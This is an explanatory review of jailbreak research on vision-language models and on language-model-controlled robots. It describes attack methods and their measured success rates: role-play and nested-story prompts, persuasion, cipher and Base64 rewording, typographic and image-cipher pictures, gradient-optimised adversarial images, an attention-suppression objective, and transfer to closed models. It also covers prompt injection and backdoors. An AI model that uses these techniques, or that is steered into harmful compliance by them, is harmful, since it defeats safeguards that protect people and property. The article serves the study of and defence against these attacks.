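# Jailbreak research on standalone vision-language models and on embodied agents, and the gap between them

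## What is a jailbreak, and what does an embodied agent add to a vision-language model?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained AI model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. On a chatbot, a successful jailbreak yields text, such as directions for making an illegal drug. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images as well as text and answer in text. Most researchers who jailbreak VLMs test them as standalone models, judging only their answers, with no tools, body or environment attached. A smaller literature, begun in 2024, covers embodied agents. In an embodied agent, a model perceives a physical or simulated scene and plans what to do, and a robot or simulator carries out the plan, so a jailbreak can result in movement.

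Papers in both fields report an "attack success rate", the share of attempted attacks that count as successful. The criteria for success differ a good deal between the two fields, and the difference starts with how a model learns to refuse.

### Refusal, and how to score its failure

Developers first train a model on huge amounts of data, much of it scraped from the internet. This stage leaves the model with some abilities and tendencies its developer does not want, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Developers use two further stages to curb these. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which can include refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the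 developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

Safety training gives a model a learned tendency to refuse certain requests, which can fail on inputs unlike those in training. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways for an attacker to find such inputs by hand. One is to make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its safety training, for instance through role-play. The other is to put the request in a form the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a rare language or a cipher. Attackers can also automate the search.

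Another language model then usually decides whether the attack worked. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes PAIR, a widely used chatbot attack in which one model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model rates the answer from 1 (benign) to 10 (a jailbreak). These steps repeat until the rating passes a threshold that the experimenter chose. Nobody follows the directions in the answer to see if they work. This is defensible for a chatbot, since the developer wanted to prevent the harmful text itself.

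The judge's test does not establish whether a robot caused the harm the attacker wanted. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful if the environment shows that harmful outcome after the agent has finished, whether or not the agent recognised the instruction as harmful. The paper calls the share of attempts that succeed the hazard success rate. A model that fails the judge's test on every attempt can still have a hazard success rate of zero.

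### From an instruction to a movement

Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, a benchmark of hazardous instructions for simulated household robots, write the agent as four modules: visual perception V, language understanding L, planning P and execution R. At time t the agent has a camera observation O and an instruction I, and three things happen:

- S = V(O) ⊕ L(I). The agent combines what it sees with what it has been told into a picture of the situation, S.
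- Π = P(S) = {a₁, …, aₖ}. The planner turns the situation into a sequence of k planned actions.
- C = R(Π, E) = {c₁, …, cₖ}. Execution turns each planned action into a command that works in the environment E, which Liu and colleagues treat as a collection of objects.

E appears only in the last line. The planner works from the agent's picture of the room, and the room itself enters only at execution. Grounding means matching the words of a plan to real objects and available commands. Executability means that the robot can carry out the plan with its commands in the current scene. A jailbreak test on a standalone VLM ends at or before the second line.

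Liu and colleagues call an instruction unsafe if the resulting plan contains at least one action whose expected harm to a person, an object or the robot itself exceeds a set threshold. Telling a household robot to pour water on a laptop is unsafe by this definition because it threatens the robot's environment.

A model may refuse a harmful instruction because of its safety training. A language jailbreak tries to prevent the refusal by rewording the instruction. AGENTSAFE defines the jailbreak as a function J that turns an instruction I into J(I), chosen to make unsafe behaviour as likely as possible while J(I) stays within a fixed distance of I in meaning. Without that limit, the rewording could drift so far that the robot complies but does something harmless, such as watering the plant next to a laptop instead of pouring water on the laptop.

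**Perception.** The agent has to find the laptop and some water, and if it mistakes a closed laptop for a tray, the attack may fail by accident. The image can also be the only evidence of danger. *SafeMind* (2025), another benchmark, distinguishes instructions that are hazardous in themselves from those that are hazardous only in a particular scene. "Empty the glass over the desk" is harmless when the desk is bare but hazardous when a laptop is on it, and a model that considers only the words has no reason to refuse.

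**Planning.** A workable plan is to find a cup, pick it up, fill it with water, find the laptop and pour the water on it. Only the last step does damage, and only because the object is a laptop. The planner may refuse, or a guardrail may intervene. A guardrail is a separate check around the agent that blocks or corrects unsafe instructions, plans or actions. The plan may also fail because the planner makes a mistake, such as leaving out the step of filling the cup.

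**Grounding.** *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives its simulated robots 17 commands, including `fillLiquid` and `pour`, so they have commands for the plan above. They couldn't carry out a plan to tip over a kettle in a kitchen without one. Even a small wording error can matter. Under the instructions for one of the benchmark's evaluations, a plan counts as incomplete if it says "finding" where the command is "find".

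**Execution.** Yin and colleagues' controller checks that an object is within reach before it acts, and it pours by turning the held object upside down. Other systems check the motion itself. The one in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) aborts if it detects a collision, a singularity (a posture in which the arm loses a direction of movement) or a discontinuity in the path. A smooth pour over a keyboard can avoid all three. The filter in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) is more relevant because it depends on what the arm is holding. It limits rotation when the gripper holds a cup of water, but not when it holds a dry sponge. With the cup, this cut the gripper's median turning speed by about 75%. The filter would presumably hinder the pour over the keyboard, but a robot that serves drinks probably couldn't leave it on all the time.

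**Outcome.** Even if the robot pours the water, it may miss the laptop. AI2-THOR, the household simulator that Yin and colleagues use, also has no "wet" state, so it can't detect a wet laptop even when the robot does everything the attacker wanted. For such cases they add a second evaluator, GPT-4, which reads the instruction and the plan and judges whether the plan would probably achieve the task. GPT-4 agreed with human raters 90 to 92% of the time, which is respectable, but it is again judging text. Some success rates for embodied agents are therefore based on written plans rather than detected outcomes, and readers have to check which kind a study reports.

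A harmful task can fail because something recognised the danger and stopped it, or because something went wrong. The two look alike from outside. Yin and colleagues try to separate them with a simple model. Let θ be the agent's success rate on safe tasks that it does not refuse, and α the chance that it detects the danger in a hazardous task it has not refused. It should then succeed on a share θ(1 − α) of those hazardous tasks and fail on purpose on a share θα. For example, using invented numbers, an agent that completes 70% of the safe tasks and 56% of the hazardous ones has an α of 0.2. It fails 14% of the hazardous tasks deliberately and 30% through incompetence.

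The calculation assumes that both sets of tasks are equally hard (they average 5.12 and 5.03 steps) and that skill and caution are independent. The second assumption seems doubtful, since models get both from the same training. Still, in all nine GPT-4 agents tested, poor planning prevented more harm than refusal and deliberate failure did. That kind of safety is unreliable because a better planner removes it.

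### Three ways to connect a model to a robot

How much of this chain exists as separate, inspectable steps depends on the design of the agent.

In the simplest design, which Liu and colleagues' agents use, the planner writes its steps in ordinary words. The VLM answers much as it would in a chat, and an adapter driven by another language model maps the objects the VLM mentions to objects in the simulator and its steps to available actions. Researchers can use almost any VLM this way without changing it. However, the adapter must translate a harmful sentence such as "Ruin the laptop with water" into commands before the agent can act on it, and this translation can fail too.

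Other planners call a robot API, a fixed list of commands. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) uses a prompt that restricts the planner to verbs such as walk, grab, switch on and pour, each with at most two targets. Such a list rules out many harmful actions. Robey and colleagues found that PAIR, an attack developed for chatbots, often got robot planners to call functions that did not exist, including one for detonating a bomb. But the list restricts only individual commands, so a sequence of allowed commands can still do harm. A household robot can reasonably be allowed to pour, and our attacker needs only ordinary commands like that one.

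A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements, without producing a readable plan in between. If told to pour water on a laptop, it may or may not tilt a cup over the keyboard, but it can't decline in words. The lack of a plan also removes one of the places for a guardrail. Wang and colleagues sort guardrails by whether they inspect the instruction and scene, the finished plan, or each action just before it runs, and the second kind has no plan to inspect in a VLA. "Jailbreak" may not be the right word for an attack on a model with no refusal to overcome.

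### What is not a jailbreak

Three other kinds of attack could also end with a wet laptop.

Prompt injection exploits the way applications join trusted instructions and untrusted material into one input, where a model may treat a piece of data as an order. In the indirect form, a third party plants the order in something the system will read. For example, the owner asks a robot to tidy the desk, and a note lying there tells it to pour water on the laptop. The owner is then the victim, whereas the user who jailbreaks a model is the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a direct attack, one that comes from the user, intended to get round restrictions on what the model may produce. The categories can still overlap. If the robot would normally refuse such an order and the note contains wording designed to defeat the refusal, the attacker has injected a jailbreak.

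An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that makes a model err. For example, a printed pattern on the laptop lid might cause the robot to mistake the laptop for a plant pot and water it when asked to water the plant. The pattern has not overcome a refusal, because the request appeared harmless to the model. Attackers can use the same kind of optimisation to cause a mistake or to break a refusal, so the technique alone does not determine whether an attack is a jailbreak.

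An attacker plants a backdoor during training by tampering with the data or the training process. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a red sticker, and then does what the attacker chose. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes a backdoor that makes a vision-language-action (VLA) model open its gripper when the trigger appears. A jailbreak targets the model as it is and needs no access to training.

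The literature does not separate jailbreaks from other attacks very strictly. In their overview of threats, Li and colleagues list jailbreaks only under planning, and adversarial and backdoor attacks at several layers. Yet their planning jailbreaks include EIRAD, one version of which merely diverts the agent from a harmless task, and they list under robot control an attack that they describe as jailbreaking a model. Because a paper's label is a weak guide, it is safer to check whether there was a refusal and whether the attack overcame it.

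### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much of the system the attacker can see. Robey and colleagues tested one system at each of three levels:

- **White-box access** means that the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights. Their example was Dolphins, NVIDIA's open-source driving model. They showed it short video clips and asked for dangerous driving plans, so no car moved.
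- **Grey-box access** means that the attacker knows part of it. They used a Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, with GPT-4o as its planner. GPT-4o steers the robot through a high-level API and has no control over the mapping and motion software underneath.
- **Black-box access** means that the attacker can only send inputs. Their example was the Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree with GPT-3.5 built in, which they could reach only by voice.

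An attacker's access to the model limits the choice of method. An attacker who has the weights can use gradients to find changes to a prompt that make compliance more likely, but the result is often a string of gibberish. Gibberish is awkward to use as a spoken command to a robot dog, which is one reason Robey and colleagues wanted an attack that produces readable sentences.

The levels describe access to the target, but an attacker can develop the attack on a different model. When Wang and colleagues tested POEX, an attack designed for embodied planners, they optimised its added text on an open model running locally, then used that text against another planner without using that planner's weights. Gradient methods can therefore work against a closed planner, as long as the text optimised on the open model also works on the closed one.

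## What has research on jailbreaking standalone vision-language models found?

A typical vision-language model (VLM) is a language model with a vision encoder attached. The encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, a connecting layer converts them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes picture and text as one sequence. An attacker can use the text, the picture or both, and researchers have jailbroken some models each way. Success rates vary greatly between models, and a picture tuned to one model is usually much less effective against another.

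### Text attacks

Attackers can use text jailbreaks unchanged on a VLM because its language model still processes the prompt. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes two weaknesses: competing objectives, where following instructions conflicts with refusing, and mismatched generalisation, where a prompt is written in a form that safety training missed. The two manual methods in the NIST catalogue exploit these weaknesses, and the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) also uses them to explain attacks with images.

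For their household robots, Liu and colleagues later took over six text methods, and kept the picture fixed while they varied the wording. All six date from 2023 or early 2024:

- JailBroken, from Wei and colleagues, exploits both weaknesses, for instance by demanding that the answer open with cheerful agreement, or by writing the request in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits.
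- DeepInception wraps the request in a story within a story, whose characters each contribute a step towards the harmful goal (Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DeepInception*, took the idea from Milgram's experiments on obedience).
- PAP, short for persuasive adversarial prompts, rewords the request with one of 40 persuasion techniques that Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, collected from social science.
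- MultiLingual translates the request into other languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), harmful answers were about three times as likely in languages with little training data as in widely used ones.
- Cipher, by Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, holds the conversation in a code such as Morse and gives the model a few coded examples of unsafe answers.
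- ReNeLLM, from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), rewrites the request and hides it in another task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, give synonyms and misspelled sensitive words as examples of the rewriting, and code completion and form filling as examples of the task.

These methods worked well on the models of their time. Wei and colleagues' attacks succeeded on over 96% of their test prompts against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 they had adapted from the developers' safety tests.

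Yuan and colleagues found that greater ability could make a model less safe. When requests were written as ASCII character codes, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 72.1% of the time, averaged over 11 subject areas, and GPT-3.5 did so 23.7% of the time. GPT-3.5 often couldn't hold a conversation in the code. People judged 48% of a sample of 50 of its answers to be natural and relevant, compared with 100% for GPT-4.

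The six methods are hard to rank from their published scores. Zeng and colleagues report that PAP succeeded over 92% of the time on GPT-4, whereas the comparison in *DeepInception* gives PAP 30.4% on the same model. Zeng and colleagues allowed ten trials and counted an answer as a success only if a judge model gave it the top mark of five. The *DeepInception* comparison contains no figure below 20%, which suggests that its figures are average marks out of five, with the lowest mark written as 20%, rather than success rates.

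Attackers can also combine methods. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, nested stories scored 41.6%, a cipher 43.6%, and the two together 62.8%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that a combination can lie outside what safety training covered even if the model has learned to resist each part, which would explain the higher combined score.

### Putting the request into a picture

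The simplest image attacks need no knowledge of the model's internals. FigStep, by Gong and colleagues, puts an unfinished list about a harmful subject in an image and asks the model to complete it. The typed prompt is harmless, and the model reads the harmful part from the image. MM-SafetyBench, a test set from 2024, pairs 1,680 harmful questions with related images. The images contain the key phrase as text, a generated picture of the subject, or both.

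In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models with both attacks and four of their own. They took their requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful tasks. In most prompts, they replaced the incriminating words with blanks that the model had to fill in from the pictures.

Their cipher uses one picture as a key, which assigns a symbol to each word, and a second picture that spells out the request in those symbols. In object replacement, they edit a realistic scene so that, for example, a banana sits where a bomb would be, and ask the model to work out what belongs there. Word replacement does the same to a word on a book cover or film poster. The riddles are visual analogies whose solutions are the missing words. They also built a text version of each attack, with nonsense words in place of symbols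 or sentences in place of scenes.

Three judge models rated every answer, and Azulay and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if at least two judges rated it clear, useful and actionable. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of five tries succeeded. In the riddle rows, a request instead counts as a success if any combination of the candidate riddles worked.

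| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 45.9 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 49.1 | 11.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture plus text | 11.5 | 6.1 | 20.3 | 6.8 | 44.6 | 60.8 |
| Cipher, text version | 10.7 | 5.7 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| Cipher, image version | 40.9 | 8.2 | 97.5 | 14.5 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| Replacement, text version | 8.1 | 16.9 | 58.8 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
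| Object replacement in image | 4.1 | 11.5 | 52.0 | 45.6 | 35.6 | 41.1 |
| Word replacement in image | 12.9 | 14.4 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Riddle, text version | 39.6 | 24.5 | 67.9 | not given | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| Riddle, image version | 13.8 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 6.3 | 29.6 | 38.4 |

A single average for VLMs would hide how much an attack's success depends on the model. GPT-5.2 resisted nearly every attack, while Gemini 3 Flash complied with almost every request in the image cipher. FigStep, the oldest of these attacks, was the most successful against Claude Haiku 4.5 and among the least successful against GPT-5.2.

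Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training in text does not automatically extend to harmful intent in pictures. The cipher results for Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly support this, since the image version succeeded almost four times as often as the text version. The rest of the table is less clear. Image attacks did better than their text versions in 11 of 23 comparisons. The text riddle succeeded more often than the image riddle on every model tested with both, and it was the most successful attack on GPT-5.2. Pictures are a weakness in some models, but these results don't show that models are generally more vulnerable to pictures than to text.

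Some of the image attacks failed because the model misread the picture. Azulay and colleagues found that models misunderstood image riddles more often than text riddles, and they warn that such attacks may grow stronger as models get better at interpreting images. Yuan and colleagues had already found in 2023 that their cipher attacks worked better on more capable models.

Azulay and colleagues also examined which words each layer of a small Qwen model favoured. When they replaced a dangerous object in the picture with a harmless one, words for the dangerous object still ranked high in the layers that deal with meaning. But in the late layers, the internal signal associated with refusal was much weaker than it was for an openly harmful picture. They tentatively suggest that the model works out what the scene implies too late for this to affect whether it refuses.

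### Optimising the pixels

In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that one specially computed image could get a model to comply with many different harmful requests. The attacker chooses some harmful requests q₁, q₂, … and writes the answer wanted for each, y₁, y₂, …. The image x is then the solution to this problem:

minimise −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ, x), with every pixel value of x within ε of the original picture.

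Here p(yᵢ | qᵢ, x) is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ when it receives request qᵢ and image x. The model's weights stay fixed. The attacker computes how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the probabilities, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises them, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The limit ε keeps the image looking normal, though some attacks omit it. This method requires white-box access.

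The target answers used to make an adversarial image need not resemble the requests it later gets models to answer. Qi and colleagues' set of target answers consists of 66 derogatory statements and contains no instructions. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) reused this set and found that the resulting images also got models to answer requests for harmful procedures.

This kind of search works much better on images than on text. A text prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change a token by a small amount. The attacker can use gradients only to guess which substitutions might help, and must then try them. Pixel values can change by small amounts, which lets the attacker follow the gradient directly. An image also gives the attacker many values to adjust, about 600,000 in a colour picture of 448 by 448 pixels, the size that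 Qwen-VL takes.

Image attacks are also harder to defend against. An optimised image can look ordinary, whereas a string of gibberish in a prompt looks suspicious. When Li, Ren and Zhu limited the change to each pixel value to 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, their images scored 0.990 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Developers also cannot train a model on more than a tiny fraction of the possible variations.

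Safety training seems to offer very little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images against 30 open VLMs one at a time and jailbroke each in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had been safety-trained.

The images can be fragile, though. One of Li, Ren and Zhu's images succeeded on 92% of requests to Qwen-VL, but on only 6% after light JPEG compression and 9% after slight blurring. Adding a little random noise made almost no difference. A service that recompresses uploaded pictures would have stopped this image most of the time, but it would be unwise to rely on recompression, because an attacker who expected it could try to allow for it when optimising the image.

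### Changing image and text together

BAP (bi-modal adversarial prompt) is a 2024 attack that uses the image and the text prompt together. In Li, Ren and Zhu's tests on MM-SafetyBench, its images succeeded 45.83% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, but only 1.73% of the time on Qwen-VL. They used BAP's previously released images and did not optimise new ones for Qwen-VL, so the low figure reflects how well the images transfer between models more than how effective BAP can be.

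*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper drop with UMK, another 2024 method, which optimises an image together with added text. UMK succeeded on 97.78% of requests to the model used to optimise it. On five other models it averaged 20.00%, lower than the 40.57% average for the same requests with no attack.

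When an attack changes both the text and the image, one of the changes may account for most of its success. Noheria and Yao (2026), in *Jailbreaks on Vision Language Model via Multimodal Reasoning*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite harmful prompts and disguise the offending parts of images, for up to five rounds. On their most harmful set of requests, changing only the images raised success from 10.57% to 13.96%. Changing only the text raised it to 49.81%, and changing both raised it to 52.08%. The evidence is weak because they tested one model and used its own ratings to decide which answers were unsafe, but it shows why a joint attack needs a text-only comparison.

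### Attacking attention

Li, Ren and Zhu tried to make optimised images more effective by targeting the model's attention mechanism. When a model generates a word, it gives each earlier position in the sequence an attention weight, and these weights add up to one. Some of the weight goes to the prefix, the part before the user's input that holds any system instructions and the markers showing whose turn it is. Li, Ren and Zhu argue that a model has to keep giving weight to the prefix to continue behaving safely.

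They therefore add two terms to the usual objective:

L = L_target + αL_suppress + βL_anchor

L_target is the quantity in the earlier formula. L_suppress is the average attention from the generated words to the prefix, and L_anchor is the negative of their attention to the image. Minimising the sum shifts attention from the prefix to the image and makes the harmful answer more likely. The attacker changes only the image and measures attention in the model's last few layers.

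On Qwen-VL, this succeeded on 94.4% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, compared with 68.8% for Qi and colleagues' method. An answer counted as a success if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labeled it unsafe. On LLaVA-1.5, the average success rate over four test sets was 60.4% with the ordinary objective, 61.0% with anchoring alone, 69.6% with suppression alone, and 80.9% with both.

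The best evidence that attention matters comes from a test in which Li, Ren and Zhu kept the attacking image unchanged but artificially increased the model's attention to the prefix, which the attack had reduced. At the strongest setting, the attack's success rate on 50 requests fell from 88% to 26%. Smaller increases were much less effective, and their effect did not grow steadily with strength. One setting lowered the success rate to 76%, while a setting twice as strong lowered it only to 84%. The strongest setting also changed how the model wrote, which makes the 26% harder to interpret.

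Loss of attention to the prefix can't be the whole explanation of image jailbreaks either. On LLaVA-1.5, Qi and colleagues' attack succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 34% for a clean picture, even though 60% of the attention was still on the prefix. Li, Ren and Zhu have probably found only one of the ways to stop a model from refusing.

### Do optimised images transfer to closed models?

An attacker who wants to use an optimised image against a closed model has to develop it on an open model, called the surrogate. The same is true of POEX's added text. FigStep and the image ciphers don't need a surrogate, because anyone can make the images without a model's weights.

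In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open VLMs and found that image jailbreaks almost never transferred between them, even when the models shared a vision encoder or a language model. They then optimised single images against eight models at once. This took no more steps than attacking one model, and the images jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

Jailbreak images showed partial transfer only between nearly identical models. Four of the models tested started from identical components, and three of them differed from the first only in having some extra training data. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness of the other three's answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, as rated by Claude 3 Opus, compared with about 87.5% for the first model. Attacking eight close relatives of a target at once worked nearly as well as attacking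 the target directly, but someone who targets a closed model is unlikely to have eight close relatives of it.

Cui and colleagues' method, UltraBreak, transfers to other models much better than earlier attacks that used a single surrogate model. They attribute the earlier failures to overfitting, in which the optimiser finds pixel patterns that make one model produce one exact sequence of words. UltraBreak instead rewards answers close in meaning to the target. It also randomly rotates, resizes and moves the image during optimisation, and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so that only robust patterns remain.

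The surviving patterns in UltraBreak's image look something like letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that these patterns transfer because many VLMs learn to read text in images. If they are right, UltraBreak works partly in the same way as typographic attacks like FigStep. In their tests on 315 requests, UltraBreak had an average success rate of 71.05% on five open models that it had not been optimised on, compared with 66.54% for FigStep. UltraBreak uses one picture for all requests, while FigStep needs a new picture for each.

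Requests with no attack already succeeded 40.57% of the time on that set, so AdvBench is a better test. On AdvBench, UltraBreak raised the average success rate from 5.96% to 52.19%. The picture accounts for only part of that increase, because UltraBreak also adds wording that pushes the model towards a step-by-step answer. On one LLaVA model, this wording alone succeeded on 91% of requests and adding the picture raised that only to 93%, but on Qwen-VL-Chat the picture raised success from 10% to 72%.

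For closed models, Cui and colleagues used a milder set of requests, partly to avoid being blocked by the providers:

| Closed model | Plain request | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.00% | 38.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.00% | 42.00% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.00% | 16.00% |
| Average | 20.00% | 32.26% |

The gain is about 12 percentage points. Cui and colleagues separated the effects of wording and picture only on open models, so some of this gain may come from the added wording.

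Li, Ren and Zhu also sent images optimised on Qwen-VL to three closed models. Their main text gives success rates of 52.0% on GPT-4o, 39.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but their detailed results for four test sets average 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8%. The lower figures are safer to use because they follow from the individual results. They are still well above the 5.9% to 11.6% that Qi and colleagues' method achieved on the same models, but there is no success rate for plain requests to compare them with.

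Optimised images now transfer to some closed models, but only modestly. The targets were small or fairly old, and neither team tested its images on models as recent as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against newer closed models, the best evidence is for attacks that use pictures people or image generators can make without access to model weights.

### What these studies assume

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker sends one prompt, perhaps with a picture, and the model answers once. Even when the attacker gets five or ten tries, each one starts a new conversation. Li, Zhou and colleagues are a partial exception, because they asked follow-up questions after a successful jailbreak and often got more specific answers. An embodied agent may have to keep going for many steps, with a new camera image after each one, and a single compliant reply does not show that it would keep going.

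The image studies also let the attacker supply the picture, so an optimised image reaches the model with almost exactly the pixel values the attacker computed. A robot normally takes its own pictures, from its own position and in whatever light there is, so an outsider would have to place something in the scene, such as a sign. The JPEG result suggests that even a small change to an optimised image before it reaches the model can make it much less effective.

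Finally, the researchers judged success from the model's text answer, but they used different standards. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality or accuracy. Li, Ren and Zhu cut answers off at 100 tokens, which is enough to tell compliance from refusal but leaves little room for usable instructions. Cui and colleagues added a second score, from 0 to 1, for how specific and convincing an answer was. On the open model GLM-4.1V, UltraBreak succeeded on 30% of AdvBench requests, but its average on this second score was only 0.19. Azulay and colleagues required useful and actionable detail, and one of their successes against GPT-5.2 was a list of well-known programs for collecting email addresses from websites.

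## Why has most jailbreak research been done on chat-style models?

When Liu and colleagues introduced AGENTSAFE in June 2025, they wrote that jailbreak research had focused mainly on standalone VLMs rather than embodied agents. They were right about the proportions, although their wording could mislead readers into thinking that nobody had jailbroken a robot by then. The reasons for the imbalance are much less certain, because researchers mention some likely causes in passing but nobody seems to have tested them.

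### Does the claim hold up?

Three jailbreaks of embodied agents came out at least six months before AGENTSAFE: BadRobot in July 2024, RoboPAIR in October and POEX in December. BadRobot uses prompts to get robots to take harmful actions, and RoboPAIR is Robey and colleagues' adaptation of PAIR. Liu and colleagues cite RoboPAIR and POEX two paragraphs before making their claim. Robey and colleagues had described much the same gap in 2024, writing that little was known about how well robots controlled by language models resist attack.

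"Standalone VLMs" is also a loose description of the earlier targets. Liu and colleagues' examples, DeepInception, PAP and the translation attack, were all developed on text-only models. The contrast is between chat-style models of every kind and embodied agents.

In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 58 attacks on robots and related systems up to 15 August 2026. Two date from before 2024, five from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 30 from the first seven and a half months of 2026. The growth is probably less steep than these counts suggest, because Li and colleagues (2026) date at least four of the 2025 attacks, including RoboPAIR, to 2024.

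Most of the 58 are attacks other than jailbreaks, such as backdoors, printed patches that confuse a camera, and interception of network messages. Only seven have "jailbreak" in the title or in the description of the method. Li and colleagues' table of attacks on planners also contains seven jailbreaks, but only three appear in both sets.

| Attack | Date | Tested on | Label in Li and colleagues' planner table | Label in Liu, Guo and colleagues' list |
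|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIRAD | 2024 | Simulator | Jailbreak | Adversarial prompt |
| Inserting and swapping words in route instructions | 2024 | Navigation datasets | Jailbreak | Not listed |
| Prompt injection against mobile robots | 2024 | Simulator | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
| BadRobot | July 2024 | Simulator and real robot | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| RoboPAIR | October 2024 | Driving videos and real robots | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
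| POEX | December 2024 | Simulator and real robot | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| BadNAVer, against navigation agents | 2025 | Simulator | Not listed | Jailbreak |
| Indirect jailbreaks placed in the environment | 2025 | Simulator | Not listed | Jailbreak |
| PINA, against navigation agents | 2026 | Simulator | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
| Blindfold, which manipulates actions | 2026 | Simulator and real robot | Not listed | Jailbreak (in title) |
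| JailWAM, against models that predict the results of actions | 2026 | Simulator | Not listed | Jailbreak |

Counting everything that either team calls a jailbreak gives eleven. For comparison, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 116 distinct jailbreak attacks in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), using a search that also ended in August 2026. POEX is the only robot attack they discuss. The ratio is roughly ten to one, but their reported search terms cover language models and software agents, not robots or images, so they probably missed both robot attacks and image-based attacks.

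The claim about proportions therefore still held in 2026, and the gap in jailbreak research may not be closing. Six of the eleven embodied jailbreaks date from 2024, two from 2025 and three from 2026. Research on attacking robots has grown quickly, but much of the growth is in attacks on VLAs. These models are the targets of 25 of the 58 attacks, and they may have no refusal behavior to overcome. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe the same shift, from asking whether a planner can be jailbroken to studying backdoors and robustness in VLAs.

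*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of agents built on language models and counted none on embodied agents. That count overstates the gap, since Liu, Guo and colleagues found 26 embodied attacks from 2024 and 2025 alone. The review defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, plans, acts and updates its state, which would include a robot. The zero is probably due more to how the review searched for papers than to a lack of research. It also suggests that people who study software agents and people who study robots don't read each other's work much.

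### Robots had nothing to jailbreak until recently

Researchers attacked robots long before language models controlled any. Li and colleagues list a 2017 attack on the iCub robot's object recognition and 2021 attacks on the planning software of self-driving cars. But conventional robots took structured goals and fixed commands, as Liu, Guo and colleagues point out, so they had no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome.

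This could explain why embodied jailbreaks started about a year after the chat attacks of 2023, though that is an inference from the dates. It explains the present imbalance less well. If a late start were the only cause, embodied jailbreaks should have multiplied since 2024 as chat jailbreaks did after 2023, but the table shows no such increase.

### Access, cost and speed

Chat experiments take little equipment or time. Anyone can download an open model and compute its gradients, and testing a closed one requires only an account. Mia and colleagues used a server with two graphics cards to test 16 defences, plus a system with no defence, against nine attacks on 50 requests each. If every defence faced every attack, that makes 7,650 attacked requests. If a trial on a real robot took two minutes, an assumed figure that is probably too low, one robot working day and night would need more than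 ten days to run the same number, and someone would have to keep resetting the room.

Robey and colleagues make part of this argument. They write that robots tend to have limited computing power and can't process queries in parallel or in batches, especially when the attacker has only black-box access. Partly for that reason, they wanted an attack that works within a few attempts, and they limited RoboPAIR to ten rounds. They also note that makers of commercial robots keep the details of their systems private. They offer these facts as reasons for their attack's design, so the claim that slow trials and closed software have kept the number of papers down is an inference.

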